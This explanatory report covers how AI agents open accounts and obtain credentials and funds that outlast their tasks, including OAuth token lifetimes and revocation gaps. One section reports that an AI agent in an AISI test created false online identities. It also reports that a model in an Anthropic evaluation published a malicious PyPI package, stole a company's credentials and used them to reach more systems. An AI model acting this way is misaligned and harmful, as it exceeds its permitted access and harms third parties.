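# Accounts, credentials and funds that AI agents acquire and that outlast the task

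## What agents acquire and why it outlasts the session

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for acting on computers and online services. The model receives an instruction, picks an action such as running a command or filling in a web form, reads the result, and repeats until the task is complete or somebody stops it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe agents as capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". A run, or session, lasts from the instruction until the agent stops, which can take anywhere from a minute to days.

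Much of what people ask agents to do online requires what a human customer would need. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, says that putting software online takes "an account, a way to pay, and an API token" (a string of characters that lets a program use the account). In April 2026 it began to let agents obtain all three. In its demonstration, the agent starts with no Cloudflare account and finishes with an account, a token, a newly bought domain and a running site. The human only has to sign in to the payments company Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and give approval when the agent asks.

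The account, the token, the domain and the site remain after the agent stops. Lasting resources are accounts, credentials and funds that stay usable after the run that obtained them. Mostly they create routine work, because somebody has to pay for them, keep them safe and eventually close them. They also bear on an older worry in AI safety, that capable agents will tend to gather more ability to act than their task needs. Researchers call this power-seeking.

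### An invented example: the conference site

The following case and its numbers are invented. A small learned society asks an agent to build a booking site for a three-day conference that opens in three weeks. The society is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. It gives the agent a virtual card with a limit of $50 a month, plus $20 in digital dollars.

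The run lasts two hours. The agent opens a free mailbox, because most services require an email address to sign up. It uses that address to open an account at a web host and pays for a $12-a-month plan with the card. It creates a key for a maps service so that visitors can see where the venue is. It also sets up a wallet to receive the $20, which the task turns out not to need. Finally, it saves the passwords and keys in a file in the project folder, reports that the site is up, and stops.

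### Accounts, credentials, payment authorisations and wallets

An account is a record at a service provider that ties a name or an email address to rights and holdings, such as files, settings, a billing arrangement and sometimes money. Signing in only gives access to that record. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms similarly defines account recovery as regaining ownership of an account and its "associated information and privileges". The owner of record is whoever the provider's files name as the holder. For the hosting account, that is whatever name the agent typed into the sign-up form, which may not be the society's.

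A credential is data that proves a right of access, such as a password, a private key or an API key (a long string that a program sends with each request to a service). Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The society's maps key is one, so it works for the booking site and for any stranger who copies it from the project folder. People often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, as Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity.

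A payment authorisation is permission to charge somebody's money within stated limits. One form is the society's virtual card, which is a card number without a physical card. Stripe uses another form in Stripe Projects, the service behind Cloudflare's demonstration. The provider receives a token that it can charge, and the agent never sees the card number. Cloudflare says the default limit is $100 a month for each provider, while Kernel, another service that agents can join through Stripe, warns customers that the default is often $50. Stripe applies the limit to each provider separately, so a user who sets $100 and signs up with three providers can owe $300 a month.

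NIST defines a wallet as software for storing and managing the keys and addresses "used for transactions". The keys come in pairs, one public and one secret. A shared ledger, not the wallet, records the balance at each address, and anyone who has the secret key for an address can move its balance. Some companies keep the secret key for the customer, which makes the wallet work more like an ordinary account.

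### Why stopping the agent closes nothing

When a run ends, the process stops on the operator's computer or rented server, and the machine frees its memory. The hosting account, the list of valid maps keys and the wallet's balance are records on other people's machines, and ordinarily nothing notifies those machines that the run has ended. The web host, for example, has received a sign-up form and a first payment, neither of which shows that the account was for a job that has now finished.

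Even if such a message existed, the host would be wrong to close the account on receiving it, because the society wanted the booking site to stay up for three weeks after the agent stops. The maps key must also outlast the agent, since visitors' browsers need it. Persistence is a problem when nobody chose it, but the provider cannot tell whether anyone did.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that the end of a process establishes only that the process has terminated. The agent's authority may already have passed into credentials, scheduled jobs, or work that a provider has accepted. In their example, an agent's task leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with a provider. The operator cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the token that started it, and sees the process exit, but a remote worker still picks up the message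 and completes the reservation. The operator would be wrong to conclude from these three correct observations that the task was over. Zhu and Wang support this with a formal model and a suite of 17 test cases, which show that it can happen but not how often.

The same gap exists on a smaller scale within a single run. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested coding agents that kept their access after the subtask that needed it ended. When that access was not revoked, all ten later attempts to use it succeeded.

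Providers mostly leave cleanup to the customer. According to Stripe's documentation, the link between a user's Stripe account and a provider "remains authorized until you explicitly remove the association". Removing a service through Stripe deletes the database or other resource that the agent set up at the provider, but not the credentials that the software already wrote to files on the user's machine. The user has to remove or overwrite those separately.

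The agent can also lose track of the mailbox, because by default agents carry no memory from one session to the next (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*). If the society starts a fresh run in the autumn, that run will have no record of the mailbox unless it reads the file in the project folder. An office could at least ask an employee who had opened an account for it. If nobody at the society opens the file either, the mailbox becomes an orphaned account, one that still works but that no responsible person knows about.

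### Three clocks

An agent's run, its credential, and the account or balance behind that credential have separate lifetimes, though people tend to treat them as one. The credential may or may not have an expiry date. How long the account or balance lasts depends on the provider's terms, on whether somebody pays, and on whether anybody closes it. Otsuka and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they list the lifetimes of different kinds of machine identity. In their list, an agent lasts for a session or a task, while a right that a person has delegated to it lasts as long as the grant.

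The task, the credential and the account can end at different times. A long task may outlast its first access token, a short-lived credential for using a service, and the agent then needs a new one to continue. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, notes the problem briefly and calls for secure ways of refreshing tokens. More often, the credential outlasts the task. The account can also outlast the credential. When the agent's access token for the web host expires, the account stays open, and anyone with the password can sign in and obtain another token. For this reason, the white paper separates revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. Revoking only the credentials may leave the identity's registration and its trust relationships with other services in place.

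A credential can stay valid after the resources it gives access to are used up. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose credential is still valid although another agent has already spent the task's whole budget. Similarly, the society's card number stays valid after the month's $50 is gone.

The table shows the state of the society's five resources if nobody does anything after the run. In this example, the host bills the card at sign-up and then monthly, and the mailbox provider closes free mailboxes after nine months without a sign-in. All terms and figures are invented.

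| Resource | One hour after the run | One month after | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox (free) | Open | Open, filling with the host's invoices | Closed for inactivity |
| Hosting account ($12 a month) | Open, site live, $12 charged | Open, site still offering places at a finished conference, $24 charged in all | Open, $156 charged in all |
| Maps API key (no expiry date) | Works | Works | Works |
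| Virtual card ($50 a month, valid for three years) | $38 left this month | $38 left this month | $38 left this month |
| Wallet | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The $156 is a minor loss. The card's limit matters more because it renews every month, even if everyone has forgotten the card, which allows up to $600 in charges over a year. The mailbox is the only resource that closes by itself, and its closure makes things worse because the host sends invoices and password-reset links there. After nine months nobody receives them, but the charges continue.

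None of the three clocks is set to the last day of the conference, the only date the society cares about. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too. That advice is sound for credentials only the agent uses, such as its access to the host's control panel, but applying it to the maps key would have blanked the map on the evening the agent finished. Each credential should instead expire when it is no longer needed, which requires somebody who knows when that is. Permission can go stale too. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), a study of eight production agents, shows that access a user legitimately approved can remain exploitable after the circumstances behind the approval have changed.

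### Created, granted and found

An agent can acquire a resource in three ways. It can create one, as it did with the mailbox, the hosting account and the maps key. Somebody can grant it one, as the society did with the card. Or it can find a credential or an account that belongs to someone else. The resource may be technically identical in all three cases, but who owns it and who can clean it up differ.

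Cloudflare's sign-up process shows how similar creating an account and granting access to one can be. If the email address on the user's Stripe account has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare opens one. If the address already has an account, the user goes through OAuth, a standard procedure for letting a program into an account without handing over the password. The agent can do much the same things either way. Afterwards, somebody must either adopt or close a new account, while an existing account should outlast the agent and the user needs only to withdraw the agent's access.

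Grants are often much cruder than OAuth. Fisher and Galluzzo describe it as common for people to give agents their own personal and work credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite an earlier source which found that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they are second-hand. Shared keys make cleanup harder, since cancelling one stops every program that uses it, and this gives a busy administrator a good reason to leave it active.

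Resources that an agent finds are the hardest to deal with. Suppose the society's project folder had contained a working key to the account of last year's webmaster, and the agent had used it. The society could not close that account because it belongs to the webmaster, who would have no reason to check it. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to widen their own access.

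The obvious remedy for resources that an agent creates or receives is a record made at the start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering an owner, an operator and a creation time for each agent before anyone issues it credentials, and lists task completion among the events that should trigger revocation. It also keeps "retired" as a separate status from deletion, so that the record of who did what remains after access ends. Agents that keep running after the user's session closes present a harder choice. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, ask organisations to decide in advance whether the credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval, but do not say which they should choose. Booth and colleagues ask the public a related question, whether an agent's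 identity should last for one task or be fixed.

The society's wallet falls into two categories, because the agent created the key and the society granted the money. Somebody therefore has to move the $20 out before deleting the key. If a volunteer tidying the project folder deletes the only copy of the key first, the ledger will still show $20 at that address, but nobody will be able to spend it.

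## How agents open accounts

An agent can get an account in three ways. It can fill in a sign-up form meant for people, its software can register itself with a service, or a platform that already knows the user can open the account at the agent's request. Most of the society's leftover accounts, credentials and funds began with a sign-up form. This is the most familiar method, and its steps make it easier to see what the other two replace.

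### The steps of a sign-up

Take the society's hosting account. Services arrange the steps in different orders, and free plans often skip some of them.

The sign-up form requires an email address. The host learns little from it beyond where to send messages, because anyone can get an address at a free mail service. The agent may have had to open the mailbox first, through a separate sign-up form, in which case it has already gained one lasting resource.

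The host then sends a link or a code to the address. When the agent follows the link or enters the code, this shows the host that whoever filled in the form can also read the mail, but doesn't identify them. The host turns the incomplete record into a working account with a password, and sends later invoices, warnings and password resets to the same address.

Many sign-up forms include a test meant to tell people from programs, such as a picture puzzle. The result is only a guess about whether a person was filling in the form at that moment, and it provides nothing anyone could use later. The test is also an odd requirement for a legitimate agent, because the host wants to know whether somebody will take responsibility for the account and pay the bill, and having a person at the keyboard does not guarantee either.

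The agent next ticks a box to accept the terms of service. The host can record when the box was ticked and which version of the terms applied, though whom an agent's tick binds is a separate legal question. This step creates a record of consent but no new means of access.

Until the agent enters a virtual card, the host has only an address and a ticked box. With the card, the host also has a charge approved by a card issuer that knows whose money it is. Banks and other financial services go further with know-your-customer checks, which establish who the customer is, usually from an identity document. The virtual card stays on file after the task, so the host can charge it again next month without asking anyone.

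Finally, the agent requests an API key from the host's control panel. The host learns nothing new about its customer from this request. Many services show the full key only once, so the agent has to save it immediately. This is one reason files of keys are found in project folders.

Only a payment or identity check gives a provider a lead to the person responsible for an account, and free accounts tend not to require one. The society's agent opened its mailbox without a payment card or an identity document, so the mail provider knows less about its customer than the web host does, even though the hosting account depends on the mailbox.

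### Why the mailbox matters most

When someone reports a forgotten password, the service sends a message to the email address on file, and whoever opens that message can choose a new password. Anyone who can read the agent's mailbox can therefore take over the hosting account, the maps account and any other account the agent opened with that address.

Relying on the mailbox to recover other accounts is both useful and risky for the society. If a volunteer deletes the password file but the secretary can still get into the mailbox, the society can recover the other accounts in an afternoon. If it has the hosting password but has lost the mailbox, it can run the site only until the host asks for a code sent by email. A mail provider might also close the idle mailbox and later give the address to a new customer, who would then receive the society's reset messages.

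A mailbox alone is not enough to reset every password, because some services also require a second proof, such as a code from a phone. Email cannot restore access to the society's wallet, because no company holds a copy of its secret key.

A simple precaution is to give the agent an email address at the society's own domain, with an inbox that the secretary also reads. The agent can still confirm its sign-ups, and the society can recover the accounts after the run.

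### Software that registers itself

The second route is narrower than a sign-up because it gives an identity to a program rather than a customer. In OAuth, the service has to recognise the program before a user can approve it. Traditionally, a developer registered the program (the "client") by hand and received a client ID that identified it to the service.

Manual registration does not work when the program and the service have no prior relationship. This is normal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. According to the MCP blog, nobody can assume they will always know which clients will connect to which servers.

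An older internet standard, RFC 7591, lets a program register itself with a service through a method called dynamic client registration. The program sends a description of itself to a registration address at the service and receives a client ID in return, without any action by the user. The service has only the information in that description, such as the program's name and the web addresses where users should be sent back after they approve. The service keeps a record of the registration, and the program keeps the client ID, sometimes with a secret. An agent that registered again on every run would leave a new record each time. Auth0, a company that sells sign-in software, criticises the method as "stateful" and burdensome to operate.

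A client record gives no access to anybody's data. In the usual flow, a user still has to sign in and approve the program before the service issues an access token. A leftover client record is therefore much less worrying than a leftover hosting account, but a token issued to that client is more worrying than the record because it can give access to the user's data.

MCP is moving from dynamic registration to client ID metadata documents. The November 2025 specification recommended these documents and made dynamic registration optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In July 2026, MCP's maintainers formally deprecated dynamic registration (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It remains available for compatibility with older software, but they intend to remove it in a later version.

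Under the newer method, the client ID is a web address. The program's developer publishes a short file there, called a metadata document, with the program's name, its client ID and the addresses to which the service may return users. When the program connects to a service, the service fetches the file and checks that the client ID in it exactly matches the web address and that the program's return address is on the list. Under the Model Context Protocol draft specification, clients that support every option should use an existing registration if they have one, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and should ask the user for the details only as a last resort.

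Less remains after a run, because the service can look the program up when it needs to and does not have to keep a separate registration for every copy. It may keep a temporary copy of the file. The lookup also shows that whoever published the description controls a particular web address, which is slightly firmer information than the service had before. It still reveals nothing about the person using the agent. Everybody who runs the same desktop program can present the same client ID, so the ID cannot distinguish the society's run from a stranger's.

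### Accounts that a platform opens

The third route relies on a company that already knows the user. Stripe Projects, for example, uses a protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe designed together. The agent runs a command to list the available services and picks one. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Stripe vouches for the user's identity and Cloudflare opens an account without requiring the user to visit a sign-up page. The credentials go back to Stripe's command-line tool, where the agent can use them.

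The user's sign-in to Stripe replaces the form's contact address, confirmation message and human check. Stripe instructs agents that, if a browser window opens for that sign-in, they should tell the user to complete it and run no further commands until the user confirms. A payment token replaces the card, and the first key arrives without a visit to a control panel.

It is less clear how much Cloudflare learns about the user. Cloudflare says in its announcement that Stripe attests to the user's identity, but not what Stripe checked beforehand. The user could be a business whose documents Stripe has examined or somebody who signed up for Stripe that morning, and Cloudflare does not say whether it can tell the two apart.

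It is also a little unclear whether a person or the agent accepts the terms of service. Cloudflare says that humans must accept its terms. Stripe's documentation, in a section on scripts and agents, lists an option that accepts providers' terms without prompting. These statements are compatible if a person has read the terms and chosen the option, but the provider's record of consent would then be a setting in a command. Neither company explains how it tells whether a person or the agent chose the option.

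The largest difference for the society would have been the mailbox. Cloudflare opens the new account under the email address the user signed in to Stripe with. If the treasurer had signed in, the hosting account would presumably have depended on the treasurer's address, which a person reads, instead of a free mailbox that nobody remembers. Stripe's tool can also list the project's provider accounts and resources, so the society would have had an inventory without needing the agent to write one.

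Stripe's route, however, makes accounts very easy to open. Stripe lists more than 60 providers, including AgentMail for email and AgentPhone and Twilio for communications, so an agent can still acquire its own mailbox. A single command can open an account at a provider before the project uses any service there, and Stripe recommends doing this before an agent session to avoid interruptions. In its guide for agents, Stripe tells them not to send users to sign up by hand for services in the catalogue. People who would have balked at filling in several sign-up forms may not notice several accounts being opened by command.

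One sign-up can also leave three copies of a credential. Stripe stores each credential in its own secret store, keeps an encrypted copy in the project folder, and by default writes a plain-text copy to a settings file on the user's machine. The tool sensibly makes that file readable only by the user and excludes it from the shared code repository.

Cloudflare invites any company with signed-in users to act as the platform, as Stripe does, and gives the maker of a coding agent as an example. That company would make one request to Cloudflare and receive a new account for its user, with a token to act on the user's behalf. The company that supplies the agent would then also vouch for the user, so Cloudflare could trust the account only as far as it could trust that company's sign-up process.

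### What tests have measured

When it announced new features for Projects, Stripe wrote that setting up accounts and managing credentials were among the tasks "still too hard for agents to do on their own". Stripe sells a solution to this problem, so its claim needs some independent support.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The model would have to pay for computers to run on, so the tasks include passing know-your-customer checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

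AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. These 11 cover obtaining a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model) and computing power, copying the model onto that computing power, and keeping it running there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

That 60% averages over very different tasks, many of them unrelated to sign-ups, so it doesn't measure how often agents succeed at opening accounts. In a more relevant breakdown by stage, the five best models from the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access. The stages most like opening and funding an account were therefore the easier ones, at least in AISI's simplified versions.

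AISI warns that success on these tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting. A simulated bank can ask for a document, but it has no fraud department that changes its methods when losses rise. More importantly for accounts that outlast the task, a simulation normally ends with the test. A real provider may accept a sign-up and then suspend the account three days later, after noticing something missed at sign-up. A test that stops at acceptance would count this as a success.

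AISI says it may also underestimate the most that models can do, because it does not always build the best possible tools around them. The figures stop at models from summer 2025, and capabilities have risen a good deal since then, so I would not read 60% as a ceiling for the models of late 2026.

Letting agents use real services makes tests more realistic, but it has gone badly. In AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, agents had live internet access and one created several false online identities, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of the tests and tighter controls on internet access. These precautions are reasonable, but they make it harder to find out how agents handle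 real sign-ups, so much of the evidence is likely to come from accidents.

### The package on the Python registry

One such accident became public in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs of the company's Claude models. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 opened a real account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software packages.

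The run was a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. According to its instructions, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the model had live access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The model found setup instructions for the fictional company's developers that included installing a package that did not exist on PyPI, and set out to publish a malicious package under that name.

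To publish the package, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. It looked for a phone number so that it could open a mailbox, but it found no free phone service and failed several times to get money for a paid one. It eventually got an address from a free email provider, registered with PyPI, and uploaded the package. One run cannot establish a pattern, but this one fits the observation that a provider learns least from a free email address.

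The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the agent had set up, and the agent used them to get into more of the company's systems. Within one run, the agent held both resources it had created (the mailbox, the registry account and the collection point) and credentials it had found.

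The model wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and did not reconsider. Anthropic saw no evidence that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, but judged that going to such lengths was not ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its environment. The run also lacked the public version's safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. It is therefore better evidence of what such a model can do than of what an ordinary customer's agent would do.

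PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, and Anthropic later notified the registry's team. Removing a package does not by itself close the account that uploaded it, and Anthropic does not say what happened to the account, the mailbox or the collection point. It also does not give the date of the run, so the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of such cases, files the incident under the day of the announcement. Anthropic identified the incident on 24 July, but without the date of the run, readers cannot work out how long the mailbox and the registry account had by then outlasted the agent that opened them.

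## How long keys and tokens keep working

A leftover account matters mainly while some credential still opens it. Some credentials stop working on a fixed date, some after a period without use, and some when the permission behind them ends. Others work until somebody deletes or replaces them.

### What sets each credential's life

A password normally works until somebody changes it. Some organisations make passwords expire, but according to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, as the page stood in April 2026, the cookies and tokens a user already has all stay valid when the password expires.

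When a user signs in, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. The website decides how long to accept it. Google lets organisations that use its cloud service require a new sign-in after as little as one hour, while many consumer sites keep people signed in for weeks. An agent using a browser can leave valid cookies in the browser's files, where few people would think to look for a credential.

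API keys usually don't expire. Columbia University's *Ensure API keys are rotated every 90 days* gives this as the reason to replace them regularly, since a thief could otherwise use a stolen key indefinitely.

A personal access token is a password substitute that a user creates for a program. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the user chooses the token's expiry date. In October 2024 GitHub began allowing its newer "fine-grained" tokens to have no expiry date in personal projects. According to GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024), developers had asked for this because they needed it before they could give up the older, less secure "classic" tokens. Inside organisations, fine-grained tokens still have a default maximum lifetime of 366 days. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* explains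 that the policy blocks longer-lived tokens from the organisation's data but does not disable them.

A signing key is a secret key that its holder uses to create credentials or sign requests. Services check the signatures against a matching public key, so the signing key works for as long as they trust that public key. That can be years if nobody sets an expiry date.

### The OAuth cycle

OAuth uses two tokens with very different lifetimes. Suppose the society's treasurer wants the agent to copy the conference timetable from a Google calendar. Google documented the following steps in August 2026.

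1. The agent's program opens a Google page that lists the permissions it wants. The treasurer signs in and approves them.
2. Google returns a code, which the program exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
3. The program sends the access token with each request to the calendar.
4. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to Google and receives a new access token.

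The treasurer takes part only in the approval. The program can repeat the last step without any prompt, "even when the user isn't present" (Jacobsen, 2022, *Use OAuth 2.0 tokens on your website, app, and servers*).

Access tokens are short-lived because many services accept them without checking with the company that issued them, which makes a stolen token hard to cancel early. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps the standard one-hour lifetime because a thief could use a stolen eight-hour token for up to eight hours. Microsoft gives each access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes so that programs do not all request new ones at once, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

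Refresh tokens last much longer. The table gives defaults for three large providers. The GitHub figures come from GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* and *Refreshing user access tokens*. Google's six-month rule comes from *Google OAuth invalid grant*, a guide by Nango, which sells tools for connecting software. A single-page app is a web application that runs almost entirely in the user's browser.

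| Credential | Default life | Effect of use or disuse | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub personal access token | User chooses, with "no expiry" an option | Ends after a year without use | July 2026 |
| GitHub app access token | 8 hours | Ends early if the program renews it | July 2026 |
| GitHub app refresh token | 6 months | Each use replaces it with a new six-month token | July 2026 |
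| Microsoft refresh token | 90 days | Each use brings a new token | April 2026 |
| Microsoft refresh token, single-page app | 24 hours | New tokens keep the original end time | April 2026 |
| Google refresh token, published app | No fixed end | Ends after six months without use (Nango) | March 2026 |
| Google refresh token, app in testing | 7 days | Not stated | August 2026 |

Customers can change some of these defaults. For example, the owner of a GitHub app can make its access tokens permanent. If the owner later turns expiry back on, tokens the app already obtained remain permanent.

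### Renewal without a limit

The agent's access token expires after 3,600 seconds, but the treasurer's approval may last for months or have no end date. Somebody who finds the token in a log, marked with its one-hour lifetime, could reasonably miss that the agent's access may continue after the token expires.

The OAuth standard describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting" but has no rule about when they expire, as Watson (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*. Watson, a Google engineer, proposes that providers tell programs about two limits. One is the longest time a program may hold a refresh token without using it. The other is the date on which the user's authorisation ends, even if the program is still using the token.

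In Watson's example, the idle limit is 7 days and the user has approved access for 10. A program that renews on day 2 has another 7 days before the idle limit and 8 days of authorisation left. If it renews on day 7, both limits are 3 days, because a refresh token must not outlast the authorisation. If it does not try to renew until day 8, its first refresh token has already expired, with 2 days of authorisation unused.

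A refresh token with no end date can keep a program's access going indefinitely. Suppose an access token lasts 60 minutes, and the refresh token lapses after 30 idle days but the provider renews it at each use. A program that renews every 29 days never loses access. Over the first year it obtains one access token at the start and twelve more by renewal, on days 29, 58 and so on up to day 348, so it holds a working access token for 13 hours in the whole year. Anybody who checked for one at a random moment would find nothing more than 99.8% of the time, although the program could have obtained one at any point.

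With a maximum age of 90 days, however, the program renews on days 29, 58 and 87, and the last refresh token lasts only three days. The program's next attempt, on day 116, fails, and the treasurer has to approve the program again.

Access can often be renewed indefinitely by default. Replying to Himan Jo's question *Does the refresh token expires after 90 days* (2022), a Microsoft employee confirmed that the 90 days were a limit on inactivity and that the default maximum age was "until revoked". GitHub gives each new refresh token another six months. An agent that runs monthly could therefore keep its access at either company for years on one approval. So could an agent using a published Google app, unless an administrator has set a session limit. Microsoft's rule for single-page apps shows that a maximum age is practical, since renewal there never extends the original 24-hour deadline.

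It can also be hard to find out which rule applies. In *I want to confirm the expiration time of the refresh token* (zhi qi, 2024), a Microsoft support moderator replies that the server does not send the expiry time to the program. Watson's proposal, still a draft, would fix this where providers adopt it. It would also treat a missing end date as meaning no fixed upper limit, which would at least make the default clear.

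Renewal can also leave old tokens that still work. GitHub disables the old refresh token when a program renews, but Microsoft does not revoke it and advises programs to delete it securely. If an agent saved a Microsoft refresh token to a project folder in March and renewed it in April, the March copy would still work until its own 90 days were up. GitHub's rule is safer, but under it a later run that relied on the March copy would need a person to approve access again.

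### Credentials that create other credentials

A refresh token creates access tokens, but under Watson's rules none of them can outlast the user's authorisation. Some credentials can create others that are not limited in this way.

The April 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* gives a command that creates an API key by sending Google the user's current access token. The token expires soon afterwards, but the key has no expiry date. An agent that creates a key a minute before the token expires still has access afterwards, so confirming that the token has expired does not show that the agent's access has ended.

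If a credential stops working at time *T* and can create others that last for a period *L*, access that began with the first credential can continue until *T* + *L*. For example, if *L* is one hour, closing the first credential at noon can leave access open until one o'clock. If *L* has no limit, access can continue indefinitely, however soon the first credential stops working. If the new credentials can create further ones, each step can add another *L*. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent an hour-long token that can create permanent keys should therefore treat the token as permanent.

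The simplest protection is to deny agents permission to create keys. Google Cloud requires a particular administrative role to manage keys, and an agent that only uses a map doesn't need that role.

Google offers service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person and come with a private signing key. The program signs a request with the key, receives an access token, and repeats this whenever the token expires, without any user's approval. The tokens can be short-lived; a Google discussion thread, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, mentions a setting that extends them to 12 hours at most. But anyone with a copy of the private key can get new tokens for as long as Google accepts the key, so the lifetime of any one token hardly matters.

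Tokens can also keep working after a password is changed. According to Microsoft's list, changing a password ends the tokens obtained with it, but not those held by server programs that can keep a secret of their own. Google revokes tokens after a password change only for certain products, chiefly mail, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. A secretary who changed the society's password after the conference might well leave the agent's access in place.

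### The maps key after the conference

The society's agent got its maps key this way. It signed in to the maps account, received a session cookie, and used that session to create the key. The cookie might last a day, but the key has no expiry date.

If the maps service was Google's, the key is a standard API key, which identifies the project to bill but not the caller. Unless somebody restricts it, anyone can use it from anywhere. It is also in the code of the booking page, where any visitor can read it. This was long considered harmless for a map. According to Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Google had told developers for over a decade that such keys were not secrets.

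Google then made the same type of key work for Gemini, its AI models. If anybody switched on Gemini in a project that already had an unrestricted maps key, anyone with that key could access files uploaded to Gemini and run up charges. Leon's team at Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 public keys that worked this way. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) repeats a developer's report of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. That amount is less certain than the flaw itself, because it comes from a Reddit post and Truffle Security sells tools for finding exposed keys. Google moved to fix the flaw.

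Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June 2026 (Google, 2026), and Google planned for it to stop accepting standard keys by September. The society's old key should no longer work with Gemini. But nobody who created a maps key in 2022 could have known that it would later give access to an AI service, and a key with no expiry date could still gain access to other services if its provider connects them.

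Google gives conflicting advice on replacing such keys. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* recommends replacing keys periodically, while Google's security guidance for its maps service describes regenerating a key as a last resort, because it can break applications. The maps guidance makes more sense for the society. Replacing a secret key locks out whoever stole the old one, but the society would have to publish the new maps key on the same page the same day, where anyone could copy it. It would gain more by restricting the key to its own website and the maps service, and by adding a reminder to the secretary's calendar to delete the key after the conference.

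### Shorter-lived alternatives

Several methods avoid leaving long-lived credentials behind, but they suit a two-hour job on one organisation's machines better than a job that an agent works on for days or resumes months later.

An organisation can issue a credential for one task, with only the rights that the task needs and an expiry time to match. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for an authorisation decision each time the agent calls a tool, instead of a broad credential at the start. With a fixed expiry time, somebody has to guess how long the work will take. A three-hour token would have covered the society's two-hour run, but it would expire on the first day of a three-day job, and adding a refresh token to prevent this brings back the problem of renewal. Google warns developers against running long jobs on a person's credentials because nobody is there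 to sign in again when the session reaches the organisation's time limit.

The agent can instead ask for approval when it needs it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the provider sends the request to the user's own device and the agent continues with other work until the user answers. This works for a run that lasts several days. An agent that resumed its run in the autumn would have to ask again, which the society would probably want. But the same white paper predicts that users will face thousands of these requests as agents multiply, and will start approving them by reflex.

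Workload identity lets an agent prove what it is without keeping an API key in a file. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, the organisation's own infrastructure checks what a program is and where it is running, then issues it a short-lived identity document. The infrastructure replaces this document automatically for as long as the program runs, so long jobs can continue without interruption, and a later run can obtain a fresh document of its own. But access lasts until somebody removes the rule for issuing the documents, so it can continue after any one document expires, just as it can after an hour-long OAuth token expires.

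SPIFFE also depends on control of the machines. The society's web host cannot see the computer the agent runs on and has no reason to trust identity documents issued there. The white paper raises this objection about agents that work across organisations, as most agents that open accounts do. These agents still need a credential that the outside service recognises.

Key-bound tokens are harder to use if stolen. The program creates a pair of keys, and the provider ties the token to the public one. The program must sign a short proof with the private key for each request, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. An OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works this way, but it helps only where the service supports it, and GitHub's documentation lists the type of its app user tokens as always "bearer".

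An agent that resumes work later needs both the saved token and its private key. If the key was only in the first run's memory, the later run cannot use the token. If the agent saves the key beside the token, anybody who copies the folder gets both. A hardware chip that never releases the key prevents anyone from copying it, but the work must then resume on the same machine.

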